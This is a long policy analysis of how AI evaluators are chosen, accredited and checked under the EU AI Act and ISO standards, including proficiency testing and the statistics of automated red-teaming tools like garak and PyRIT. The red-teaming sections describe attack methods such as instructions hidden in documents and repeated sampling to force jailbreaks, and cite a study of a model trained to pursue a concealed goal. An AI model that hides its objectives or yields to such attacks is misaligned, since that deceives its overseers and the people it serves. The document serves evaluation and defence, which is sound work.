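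Earlier appointments by the Commission also count in this assessment, though the regulation does not make clear whether they help or harm a candidate. Providers can object to an expert, but the Commission has grounds to end the appointment only if the objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the criteria.

In its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, called for significant improvements to the draft. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, the Future of Life Institute, a civil society organization, welcomed the framework and the legal certainty it would bring.

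*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that by November 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to ensure the rules are fully enforced, including by escalating from such requests to evaluations, fines and removing models from the market. The signatories argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations.

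### The Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel advises the AI Office and can warn it about dangerous models, but it does not license evaluators. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits it to 60 experts, whom the Commission appoints for renewable two-year terms after a public call. A simple majority of members can issue a "qualified alert" about a model, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. If a member working on a task for the panel needs documents from a provider, a third of the panel must support the request, and the AI Office can still refuse it.

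Panel members may not be employed by an AI provider during their term or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their interests, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. Outsiders can therefore check the panel more easily than the evaluators in most private testing, whose contracts are usually confidential.

The panel is a limited source of evaluators, however. At least four fifths of its members must be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, which leaves at most 12 of the 60 places for everyone else, including the Americans and Britons who do much of the current testing. The Commission also tries to appoint one to three experts from each participating country. These rules suit an advisory body that serves all member states better than they suit a team of specialists in, say, biological weapons, for which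 the Commission would probably need its open calls or procurement. If a panel member takes on an evaluation, the Commission must relieve that person of any panel task that the work could compromise.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chaired the panel in November 2026, with Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

### How developers choose evaluators in practice

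*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed outside assessments of frontier models up to December 2025. Most evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. Developers gave a few evaluators early or privileged access, usually under individually negotiated contracts whose terms were rarely public. Participation was voluntary, and a developer could strongly influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and whether the evaluator published it. Some developers' reports did not name the outside evaluators.

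Government institutes have had some of the deepest access. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release, in some cases with access to internal documents and the model's written reasoning. Brundage and colleagues report that these tests found safety problems that the developers then fixed. The institutes are publicly funded, so their budgets do not depend on pleasing a developer.

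The UK institute earned its reputation largely through recruitment. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter note that the institute has no regulation to enforce, yet it attracted experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by seeking them out, hiring quickly and paying well above normal government rates. Their expertise makes the institute credible to developers, but some of them are examining their former employers.

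METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Reviewing a company's reasoning can reveal a weak argument that more model tests would not. But METR needs the company to share the relevant information, and a company may not invite back a non-profit that publishes harsh findings.

Contractors are in an even weaker position. A developer that hires a specialist firm to attack a model or write test questions can set the scope and keep the results. If the developer directs the work, it counts as first-party assessment.

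OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed each other's models. Each has the skills and the commercial interest to find faults in the other's work, but may hesitate to set a standard that its own models would fail. A notified body could not have this relationship with a provider, because the AI Act requires such bodies to be independent of the provider's competitors.

| Evaluator | Who chooses it | Access | Funding | Publication | Can the developer refuse? |
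|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Institute and developer agree | Sometimes includes written reasoning and internal documents | Public money | By agreement | Yes, where testing is voluntary |
| Non-profit such as METR | Usually the developer | Varies widely | Mainly donations; some groups also receive developer support | By agreement | Yes |
| Contractor | Developer | Set by contract | Developer | Set by contract | Yes |
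| External evaluator under Appendix 3.5 | Developer, using the Code's criteria | "Adequate" access, time and computing power | Developer supplies resources for the tests | Evaluator, within confidentiality terms | A particular evaluator, yes; all of them, only under an exception |
| Expert under Article 92 | European Commission | Up to the level of the provider's employees | Commission | Expert must keep sensitive information confidential | No |

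Two government initiatives in 2026 did little to settle who should test AI models. In the United States, a June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government itself access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November, promises outside testing only "where appropriate", The Next Web reported.

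### Proposals for graded audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* also has the most detailed proposal for changing these arrangements. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former OpenAI policy researcher who co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. Other contributors work at METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and Fathom, the organisation that sponsored California's SB 813. Several of these organisations could gain work or influence if audits became routine, although, according to the paper, contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

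The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade audits by how much confidence they justify. At AAL-1, the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues regard this as the best current practice and cite METR's review for Anthropic as one of the first examples. AAL-2 requires more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

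At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, because auditors lack the necessary techniques and organisation. The levels would help readers interpret a favourable report. A buyer who sees "independently audited" today cannot tell whether the auditor used the public chatbot for a week or inspected training records and interviewed staff.

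Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company as well as individual models. An auditor might correctly find that a company's public chatbot reliably refuses to help with cyberattacks. But the company may also run a more capable internal model without those safeguards, or store the chatbot's weights where a thief could copy them and remove the refusals. An audit of the chatbot alone would then mislead readers about the danger from the company. Changes to the software around a model can also make a finding obsolete within days, so Brundage and colleagues propose that findings expire automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold.

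This goes well beyond testing a model before release, and few current evaluators have all the skills it requires. A lead auditor might need subcontractors for biology, cybersecurity, computing hardware and corporate governance. The paper therefore proposes an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would supervise the profession and could revoke accreditation, while the government would have final approval of its standards. This arrangement is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

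Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight to audits by government alone. They argue that most governments struggle to recruit enough specialists and keep up with new models, and that private auditors keep one institution from gaining too much power over AI. The British institute shows that a government can recruit such specialists if it changes its hiring rules, but not that many governments will do so or that one institute could audit every leading company in depth.

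### Should accreditation start now?

The argument for starting accreditation early is that a developer can currently choose its evaluator, decide what the evaluator sees, and then describe it as independent and qualified. An accreditor could verify whether an evaluator has the expertise and security it claims. This would help the AI Office check the explanations that companies give under the Code, and let a capable but little-known evaluator prove itself without first winning a developer's favour.

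Waiting also puts people at risk, though legislators may write stricter rules after a disaster. Brundage and colleagues point out that many industries accepted rigorous outside checks only after one. The United States began requiring approval of medicines before sale after a toxic preparation of sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937.

The case against accreditation is that accreditors would have little settled practice to examine. Test questions may have leaked into a model's training data, and researchers disagree about whether a benchmark measures the ability its name suggests. Red-teaming results depend heavily on the testers' skill. If an accreditor approved evaluators for following a particular set of tests, the evaluators would have a reason to keep using those tests after models had become too capable for them, and developers could train their models to pass. The cost of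 accreditation could also drive out small research groups, which may be inventing better tests. The UK government gave similar reasons when it judged accreditation of AI assurance firms premature.

These objections apply mainly to accrediting methods. An accreditor can already check whether an evaluator discloses its contracts, protects confidential data, keeps records that another team could follow and reports the limits of its access. It can also check two of the Code's criteria for external evaluators, information security and the protection of commercial secrets. Accreditation could begin with these checks and cover technical methods later, one speciality at a time and for short periods. The certificate would have to state plainly that the accreditor had not approved the evaluator's tests, because developers would otherwise soon advertise it as evidence of such approval.

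## What must an evaluator know, and how is that checked?

A person, a team or an organisation can be competent to evaluate AI. Suppose a certifier sends three auditors to the company that makes the ticket-counter software from the earlier example. One understands machine learning, another has audited companies for years, and the third knows data-protection law. None could do the whole job alone, but together they may be able to. The certifier itself is competent if it can work out which skills the job requires, choose people who have them and notice when their work is poor.

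The knowledge needed for an AI audit is usually spread across several people. Accreditation applies to organisations and personal certificates to individuals, but no one issues certificates to teams. Article 31 of the AI Act also applies to the organisation. It requires a notified body to have access to enough experienced staff but sets no examination for them. An accreditor therefore has to look at how the organisation puts each team together.

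### Auditors of AI management systems

ISO/IEC 42006 contains the most detailed competence rules for AI evaluators, though the people it covers may never test a model. It applies to bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. It adds requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management-system certifiers (ISO/IEC, 2025).

The general standard lets a certifier define what its staff must know for each kind of management system. It also requires the certifier to have different people conduct the audit and make the certification decision, to audit each client every year, and to recertify the client in the third year. ISO/IEC 42006 adds minimum requirements for AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form from an Indian accreditation body, reproduces clauses from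 both standards and has a blank column where a certifier must show which of its procedures meets each clause.

| Role | What ISO/IEC 42006 requires |
|---|---|
| Person who reviews the application and picks the team | Knowledge of ISO/IEC 42001, AI law, basic AI concepts, and the terms and risks of the client's sector |
| Each auditor | University-level education or equivalent; four years' practical work in IT or data protection and one year related to AI systems; 24 hours of training; recent auditing experience |
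| Audit team as a whole | Knowledge of algorithms, machine learning, data quality, bias, risk and impact assessment, and software development |
| Team leader | Active part in at least three full management-system audits, under an experienced AI management auditor |
| Person who reviews the audit report | Much the same knowledge and experience as the auditors |
| Person who makes the final decision | More general knowledge is enough if someone else reviews the report |

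An auditor's recent experience can be ten audit days or three audits in the past five years, and those audits can be of ordinary quality management or information security. The year of AI-related work need not include building or testing a model. Each auditor must be able to apply some knowledge of AI, but the team can divide the technical aspects of the client's activity among its members. A team could therefore meet the standard with only one machine-learning specialist, and the quality of the audit would depend heavily on whether that person examined the right things.

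Few people had audited AI management systems when the standard appeared in July 2025. For a transitional period of up to two years, team leaders may count audits under ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, in place of AI audits. This allowance was probably unavoidable, but some of the first certificates come from teams whose leaders had mostly audited systems other than AI management systems.

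ISO/IEC 42006 also tightens the rules on independence. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and may not carry out their internal audits under another name. It can hire freelance auditors but cannot outsource the audit to another firm. Before the audit, the certifier must ask the client to report any records the client will withhold, such as source code or raw data. The audit cannot go ahead if the team needs those records to do its job. A binding annex sets out how to calculate audit time, which makes it harder for certifiers to compete by offering shorter audits.

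### A certificate about management

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI and does not show that any model is safe. The American National Standards Institute's *ISO/IEC 42001* states that the standard "does not certify products or services". Every certificate under ISO/IEC 42006 must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A management-system audit is also not a legal compliance audit, according to a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1.

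The ticket-counter company could follow its procedure for measuring errors by age group and find that the software often misreads older customers. It could then record and accept the risk. An auditor would check whether the company had assessed and treated the risk as its own policy requires. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no error rate at which the company must withdraw the software.

The Standards Council of Canada, an accreditor, encountered this limit when it ran a pilot before ISO/IEC 42001 was final, with one track auditing organisations and another reviewing AI products and services. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) reports a key lesson from the pilot, that the standard is "intentionally general" and higher-risk uses need sector schemes with testable criteria. Sartoretto works for the council, which has an interest in promoting these certificates,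 so the admission that they are not enough on their own deserves some weight.

The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) explains that a product certifier can use a client's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as part of its evidence, to avoid repeating work. Someone would still have to examine the product.

### Certifying products and running tests

Evaluators working under ISO/IEC 17065, for product certifiers, and ISO/IEC 17025, for laboratories, examine the AI system more directly, but neither standard lists any AI knowledge they must have. A product certifier must define the competence that each job requires, then train, authorise and monitor its staff accordingly. People who took no part in the evaluation must review the results and decide on the certificate. Any tests in the evaluation must meet the applicable requirements of ISO/IEC 17025. The main skill is judging whether the evidence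 is good enough to show that the product meets each requirement.

A laboratory's main skill is measurement. It must authorise particular people to run a method, change it or interpret its results, and it must validate any method it has developed itself, including the software it relies on. It must also evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements. In the earlier example, the ticket-counter software agreed with the labels on 88% of 10,000 images. If the images were a random sample, the 95% margin of error from chance alone would be about 0.6 percentage points either way, and a competent laboratory would report it with the result.

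Most standards for testing AI in laboratories are unfinished. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, shows that the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI and prEN 18285, a European framework for AI conformity assessment, were still under development in July 2026. Until such standards are finished, an accreditor's assessor has to judge each laboratory's own method, which may take almost as much expertise as devising it.

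### How security evaluators qualify

IT security has dealt with a similar problem for decades, because a security test depends on the tester's ingenuity as well as the procedure. Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is an international framework for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. The manufacturer states which threats the product should resist. A laboratory examines the design and development process, tests the product and looks for ways to attack it. A certification body, often a government agency, reviews the laboratory's reports and decides whether to issue a certificate.

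Laboratories generally need ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation and approval from the national scheme. Some schemes require new laboratories to complete a supervised trial evaluation. Under the EU's version of Common Criteria, laboratories that work at the "high" assurance level also need authorisation from the national cybersecurity authority. They must show they can test whether a product resists skilled, well-funded attackers.

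The ISO/IEC 19896 series covers the competence of individual testers and evaluators. Its first edition (2018) divides competence into knowledge, skills, experience, education and effectiveness, which is the ability to apply the other four productively. One part of the series is for testers of cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data and store keys, and another is for Common Criteria evaluators. The separation makes sense because module testers mostly check a fixed list of requirements, while Common Criteria evaluators also have to search for weaknesses that no one has listed. Even among Common Criteria evaluators, someone who can review a firewall's documentation may not know how to extract a secret key from a chip by measuring its power consumption.

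Common Criteria laboratories also rate attacks on a shared scale, adding up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment that an attack requires. Two laboratories may still award different points, but the certification body can see which factors they scored differently. AI evaluators have no equally established scale.

Qualified evaluators still miss things. In 2017 independent researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their colleagues found a flaw in the way some Infineon chips generated encryption keys. The chips were used in about 750,000 Estonian identity cards, and evaluators had missed the flaw when the chips were certified under Common Criteria. This is a reason to keep outside research possible even where evaluators have to be approved.

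AI regulators could copy much of this arrangement now, including competence requirements for each speciality, supervised trial evaluations and a reviewer who reads every report. One exception is the shared test methodology, which AI does not have yet.

### Certificates for individuals

Individuals can already earn accredited AI certificates, although these do not necessarily cover testing. TRECCERT, a company that certifies professionals, has announced that ANAB, the ANSI National Accreditation Board, accredited its ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor and Lead Implementer programmes under ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for bodies that certify people. The accreditation is evidence that TRECCERT runs its certification properly, but it does not mean that ANAB has watched certificate holders at work.

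The sponsored article *ISO/IEC 17024:2026* reports that bodies with ANAB accreditation have until 31 March 2029 to switch to the new edition of ISO/IEC 17024. ANAB's *Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* describes AI programmes for management systems and for personnel certification, neither of which establishes that a laboratory can test a model.

EN 18274:2026 is a European standard that sets competence requirements for professional AI ethicists, who help organisations recognise and deal with ethical questions about AI. An ethicist could help a team examine whether a company has considered who its software might harm, but competence in ethics does not qualify anyone to run a red-team test or calculate an error rate. Unlike EN 18286, the quality management standard, EN 18274 does not appear to have been cited under the AI Act, so following it creates no presumption of conformity.

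No published study appears to show that people with any of these certificates produce better AI evaluations than people without them. Hours of training and years of experience are easy to verify, but they do not measure what an evaluator is able to find. Basic training might have prevented some of the errors in New York's bias audits, but not the gaps in the audit data.

Researchers could test certification directly and fairly simply by giving certified and uncertified evaluators the same AI systems with known faults, then counting the faults each group finds and the false alarms it raises. Without such evidence, a certificate is still useful to a client, but only as a sign that its holder knows the relevant standard and has passed an examination.

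### How accreditors check competence

Accreditors examine a certifier's documents, visit its offices and watch its auditors at work. ANAB's *Management Systems Accreditation Manual* (2021) describes this process for management-system certifiers in general.

In the document review, an assessor compares the certifier's written procedures with the accreditation requirements. Assessors use the Indian form for this comparison. They can use it to find out that a certifier forgot to require a year of AI experience, but not to check whether the people the certifier hires have that experience.

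In the office assessment, an assessor checks whether the certifier follows its procedures. Before its first office assessment, an applicant must have at least one complete client file, from the application to a draft certificate. The assessor can then compare the skills the certifier thought the job required with the records of the people it sent.

In a witnessed audit, ANAB's assessors watch the certifier's team carry out a full audit of a real client. For a first accreditation, they observe both stages of the audit. In the first stage, the team reviews the design of the management system and the client's readiness. In the second, it checks whether the client does what its policies require. ANAB sends as many assessors as there are auditors, not counting technical experts. A client that refuses to let ANAB watch loses its accredited certificate and cannot get another by moving to a different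 ANAB-accredited certifier.

Watching auditors work is better evidence of their competence than reading their CVs, but it has limits. The auditors know that someone is watching, and ANAB schedules initial assessments about 120 days ahead. After accreditation, it normally witnesses audits once a year for each standard, so a certifier that performs 200 AI audits a year may have ANAB present at only one. The assessor also has to notice what the auditors fail to ask. An assessor who doesn't know that test data can leak into training data won't notice if the auditors never ask the client about it.

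Accreditors began this work before the standard for it was final. ANAB launched its programme for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers in January 2024, and ANSI counted 15 applicants early on. The Standards Council of Canada accredited its first certifier, MHM Advisory, against a draft of ISO/IEC 42006 and then moved it to the final text. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* now lists the 2025 edition of ISO/IEC 42006 among its requirements, along with ANAB's own Accreditation Rule 59.

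By March 2026 at least one certifier, BSI, had three accreditations for the same work, having added ANAB's to those it held from the British and Dutch accreditors (BSI, 2026). This helps BSI sell certificates in several markets, but the three accreditations are not necessarily three independent checks of its competence, because ANAB's manual allows ANAB to accept other recognised accreditors' assessments in place of its own.

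### Proficiency testing

Proficiency testing is a more direct check on laboratories. An organiser sends every laboratory the same item and compares the results with an assigned value, the best available estimate of the right answer. For instance, water laboratories might receive bottles from one batch with a known concentration of lead. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to monitor their performance through proficiency tests or other comparisons where these are available and appropriate.

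The organiser usually converts each result into a z-score:

z = (x − assigned value) / standard deviation for proficiency assessment

Here x is the laboratory's result. The standard deviation for proficiency assessment represents how much disagreement the organiser considers normal or tolerable. By convention, a score from −2 to 2 is satisfactory, a score of 3 or more in either direction is a failure that the laboratory must investigate, and anything in between is a warning.

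Suppose three laboratories test how often an AI model gives a forbidden answer. The assigned value is 12% and the standard deviation is 3 percentage points.

| Laboratory | Reported failure rate | Calculation | z-score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | (10 − 12) / 3 | −0.67 | Satisfactory |
| B | 14% | (14 − 12) / 3 | 0.67 | Satisfactory |
| C | 22% | (22 − 12) / 3 | 3.33 | Fails |

Laboratory C may have counted harmless answers as failures, changed the model's settings or made a mistake in a spreadsheet. The score is a reason to look for the cause, but it doesn't identify it.

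These outcomes depend on the organiser's choices. If no one knows the true rate, the organiser might use the median of the three results, 14%, as the assigned value. The scores would then be −1.33, 0 and 2.67, and Laboratory C would get only a warning. If A and B had made the same mistake, C could be the only one that was right. If the organiser kept the original assigned value but used a deviation of 5 points, C would score 2 and pass.

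The number of prompts also matters. If the true failure rate is 12% and a laboratory tries only about 120 prompts, chance alone gives its measured rate a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The organiser would have to require many more prompts to distinguish poor work from chance variation.

### What AI lacks for proficiency testing

AI evaluation lacks stable reference systems and agreed true values. Laboratories that test water can each be given a bottle of the same water from a well-mixed batch. But a developer can change a hosted AI model between one laboratory's test and the next, and even an unchanged model may answer the same prompt differently when asked again. An organiser can prevent developer changes by using an open-weight model, which laboratories can download and keep, though differences in hardware and settings can still affect the results.

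Agreeing on true values is harder because someone has to decide what counts as a failure. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) used three AI models to grade the same pairs of medical answers, each made up of an original answer and a version in which another model had inserted errors. A grader could favour either answer or score them equally. All three graders reached the same outcome for about 38% of the pairs, two of the three agreed for 53.6%, and all three differed for 8.8%. If an organiser took one grader's verdicts as the true values, the test would measure whether laboratories had chosen the same grader.

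A judge may also favour models from its own developer. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) estimated that GPT-5.5 gained about 10 percentage points when the judge came from the same provider, after adjusting for each judge's general leniency. The confidence interval included zero, so the result is a reason for caution but doesn't establish a bias.

### When institutes test the same model

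In October and November 2024, the government AI safety institutes of Singapore, the United States and Britain came fairly close to an inter-laboratory comparison. They tested the same open-weight model, Llama-3.1 405B, on public benchmarks (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024).

The first benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems with known answers. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, but their results differed by more than 5 percentage points. By sharing their code and reading the transcripts together, the teams traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer and how long a response they allowed. Singapore's figure then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the United States.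 Proficiency testing is meant to reveal such problems, which a laboratory working alone might never notice.

The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions whose answers are not in the text. The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for it. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 73.3 in the UK's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the US test. The US team let the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions. None of the three made an error, so there was no single correct score. The highest score best shows what the model can do with help, while a lower one may be closer to what an ordinary user would get.

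The pilot was not strictly a proficiency test, because the teams met every week, debugged their code together and had no pass mark. The institutes also acknowledged that both benchmarks were probably too easy for leading models. But three well-resourced government teams still differed by 5 points on school arithmetic, so a buyer has little basis for comparing two commercial laboratories' safety scores without seeing the settings each laboratory used.

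Later exercises moved towards safety but made it harder to compare laboratories. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025) describes a joint exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third exercise, reported in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested AI agents, which can take actions with software tools. The researchers assembled 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks of sensitive information, and ran them in English and eight other languages. Two AI models judged the agents' behaviour, human annotators checked it, and the researchers calculated how often a judge and a human disagreed about whether an agent had passed.

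Singapore ran the main tests of fraud and leaks, while partners elsewhere worked on their own languages, so that part of the exercise compared languages and judges more than laboratories. The annotators could see the judge models' verdicts, which may have made the two agree more often. The cybersecurity part was closer to a laboratory comparison. Three members of the network, including the European Commission's AI Office, ran those evaluations, according to the Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

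An organiser could plant a fault in a system so that the correct answer is known. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth had less access to the model and its training data, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill. An accreditor could run similar exercises, give every laboratory the same access, and score each laboratory on the faults it found and the false alarms it raised. Such a test would cover only the faults the organisers thought to plant. A laboratory that found a hidden goal in a language model might also still be poor at measuring errors in face-analysis software.

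## What do automated red-teaming products measure?

An automated red-teaming product sends many attacks to an AI system. Its main score is usually the attack success rate, the share of those attacks judged successful. A low score is evidence that one version of the system, in one configuration, withstood one set of attacks, according to one judge. It is much weaker evidence that the system would withstand different attacks.

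### From attacks to a report

Suppose a bank wants to test a customer-service chatbot that must never reveal one customer's details to another. The red-teaming product first needs attacks. It may take them from a library of prompts that worked on earlier systems, or use a language model to write new ones and rework those that fail. Some attacks are a single message, while others develop over a conversation or hide instructions in a document the chatbot reads.

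The product sends each attack to the system under test, often more than once because the answers vary. The bank has to decide whether that system is the underlying model or the finished chatbot. The model on its own may fail on attacks that the chatbot's filters and instructions would stop. The chatbot has access to account records, so it may also fail in ways the model cannot.

The product then has to identify which responses are failures. If the testers have planted an invented account number, a simple program can search the responses for it. Failures such as dangerous advice are harder to define, so products commonly use a judge model, an AI model that classifies another model's output as a failure or not. The product reports the number of failures divided by the number of attempts, usually with a breakdown by type of attack.

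The open-source scanner garak, which NVIDIA runs and supports, follows this pattern. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) describes 33 categories in garak, each with a handful of probes that specify the prompts and the criteria for evaluating the responses. Some of garak's detectors look for keywords and others are trained models. The tool saves every response in a file and summarises the results on a web page, but readers can't inspect individual failures there, so a bank that received only the summary could not check whether the flagged answers were really failures. A run can be quite small. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) used 35 probe variants in seven categories and sampled each three times per model.

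*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) lists garak, Microsoft's PyRIT, Meta's CyberSecEval and Promptfoo among the most widely adopted tools. PyRIT is closer to a toolbox than a finished test. It supports attacks that run over several turns and in several media, but operators have to know which attacks suit the target and how to combine them, so two testers who both report "a PyRIT assessment" may have run very different tests.

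Commercial firms also publish measurements. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* covers attacks on AI models doing office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Gray Swan, a security company, sells private evaluations to AI developers and pays members of the public to attack models. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported that the version of the contest that opened in October had a prize fund of $300,000.

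### What automation does well

A person can write and assess perhaps a few dozen careful attacks in a day, while a scanner can run thousands overnight. NVIDIA makes this case for garak, describing its coverage as "far exceeding" what manual methods allow (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). The company treats garak as a highest-priority assessment before it releases a model. PyRIT similarly let Microsoft's red team move from fully manual probing to red-teaming supported by automation, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025).

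The ability to repeat tests is probably the greater advantage. If the bank changes its chatbot's instructions on Tuesday, it can run the same attacks on Wednesday and see whether an old weakness has come back. This takes some computing time and very little staff time, whereas few organisations could afford to bring back a human red team after every change.

However, a scanner mostly looks for kinds of failure that someone has already catalogued. The reviewers who assessed NVIDIA's safety framework gave it 0% for open-ended red-teaming by third parties, even though NVIDIA has its own scanner, garak. They wanted qualified experts to look for risks that no one had considered before.

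### What no failures means

If the product makes 300 independent attempts on the bank's chatbot and none succeeds, the score is 0%, but the true success rate could be higher. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The 95% upper bound on the true rate is therefore about 1%. For other sample sizes with no successes, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

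This bound covers only attacks like the 300 in the test. If those were all in English, it gives no bound for attacks in Polish. The attempts also have to be independent, and 300 runs that reuse the same 30 prompts are not.

An attacker can usually try again, so even an attack that rarely works can be likely to succeed eventually. If an attack works 1% of the time, the probability that it works at least once in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

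| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 tries | In 100 tries | In 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Which column matters more depends on the use. The rate per attempt is fairly informative if the bank locks an account after five suspicious messages, but the bank should care more about the right-hand column if anyone can open new sessions all night.

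### What an imperfect judge does to the score

Suppose the chatbot fails in 2% of attempts. The judge model catches 90% of real failures (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of acceptable responses (its specificity). In 1,000 attempts there are 20 real failures, of which the judge catches 18. It also wrongly flags 49 of the 980 acceptable responses. The product therefore reports 67 failures, or 6.7%, which is more than three times the true rate. Nearly three quarters of the flagged responses are false alarms.

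Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here, (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02, which recovers the true 2%.

Testers don't know the judge's exact sensitivity and specificity, so they have to estimate them from responses that people have labelled. If the real specificity in this example were 97%, the same observed 6.7% would mean a true rate of 4.3%. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. By their formula, even with an unlimited number of automated attempts, the bank would need people to label about 2,400 acceptable responses to estimate the corrected rate to within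 one percentage point. Without a judge, it could get the same precision by having people label about 750 randomly chosen responses. When failures are rare, a judge therefore saves labour only if the bank can reuse the same labelled set for many tests.

Reusing one set of judge error rates across models is risky, because a judge that works well on one model's answers may work badly on another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judge models grade two small models' answers to exam questions. He scored each judge as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 for the answers of Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for those of Gemma 3. In the biology tests, a correction that used the same error rates for both models could rank the worse model above the better one with high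 confidence. The study used exam answers rather than attacks, but the same arithmetic applies to both. Fiedler recommends checking the judge separately on each model before relying on a shared correction.

### When can two success rates be compared?

Vendors and researchers use attack success rates mostly for comparisons, such as showing that one model is safer than another or that a fix worked. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these comparisons are unsound. They consider a comparison meaningful if the two rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. Nearly all of these researchers work at Microsoft, which makes one of the main red-teaming tools.

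Their main example of the first problem is a published comparison of two attack methods on the same model, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The researchers generated 392 responses to each forbidden request for the first method and selected the most promising, but generated only one for the second. With 392 tries, a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The two rates therefore measured different things, and the gap between them did not show that the first method was better.

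Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of repetition alone. They sent a Llama 2 model 160 undisguised requests from another study and sampled 50 responses to each, at a setting that made the responses more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of the 17 attack methods in the original study had scored 88%, with a slightly different judge. A product that advertises sophisticated attacks should therefore show that they succeed more often than repeating the plain request.

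The second condition fails if the test prompts do not represent what the score is supposed to measure. Those 160 requests were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied. Yet the original study had reported success rates above 80% in that category as a sign of weak safeguards.

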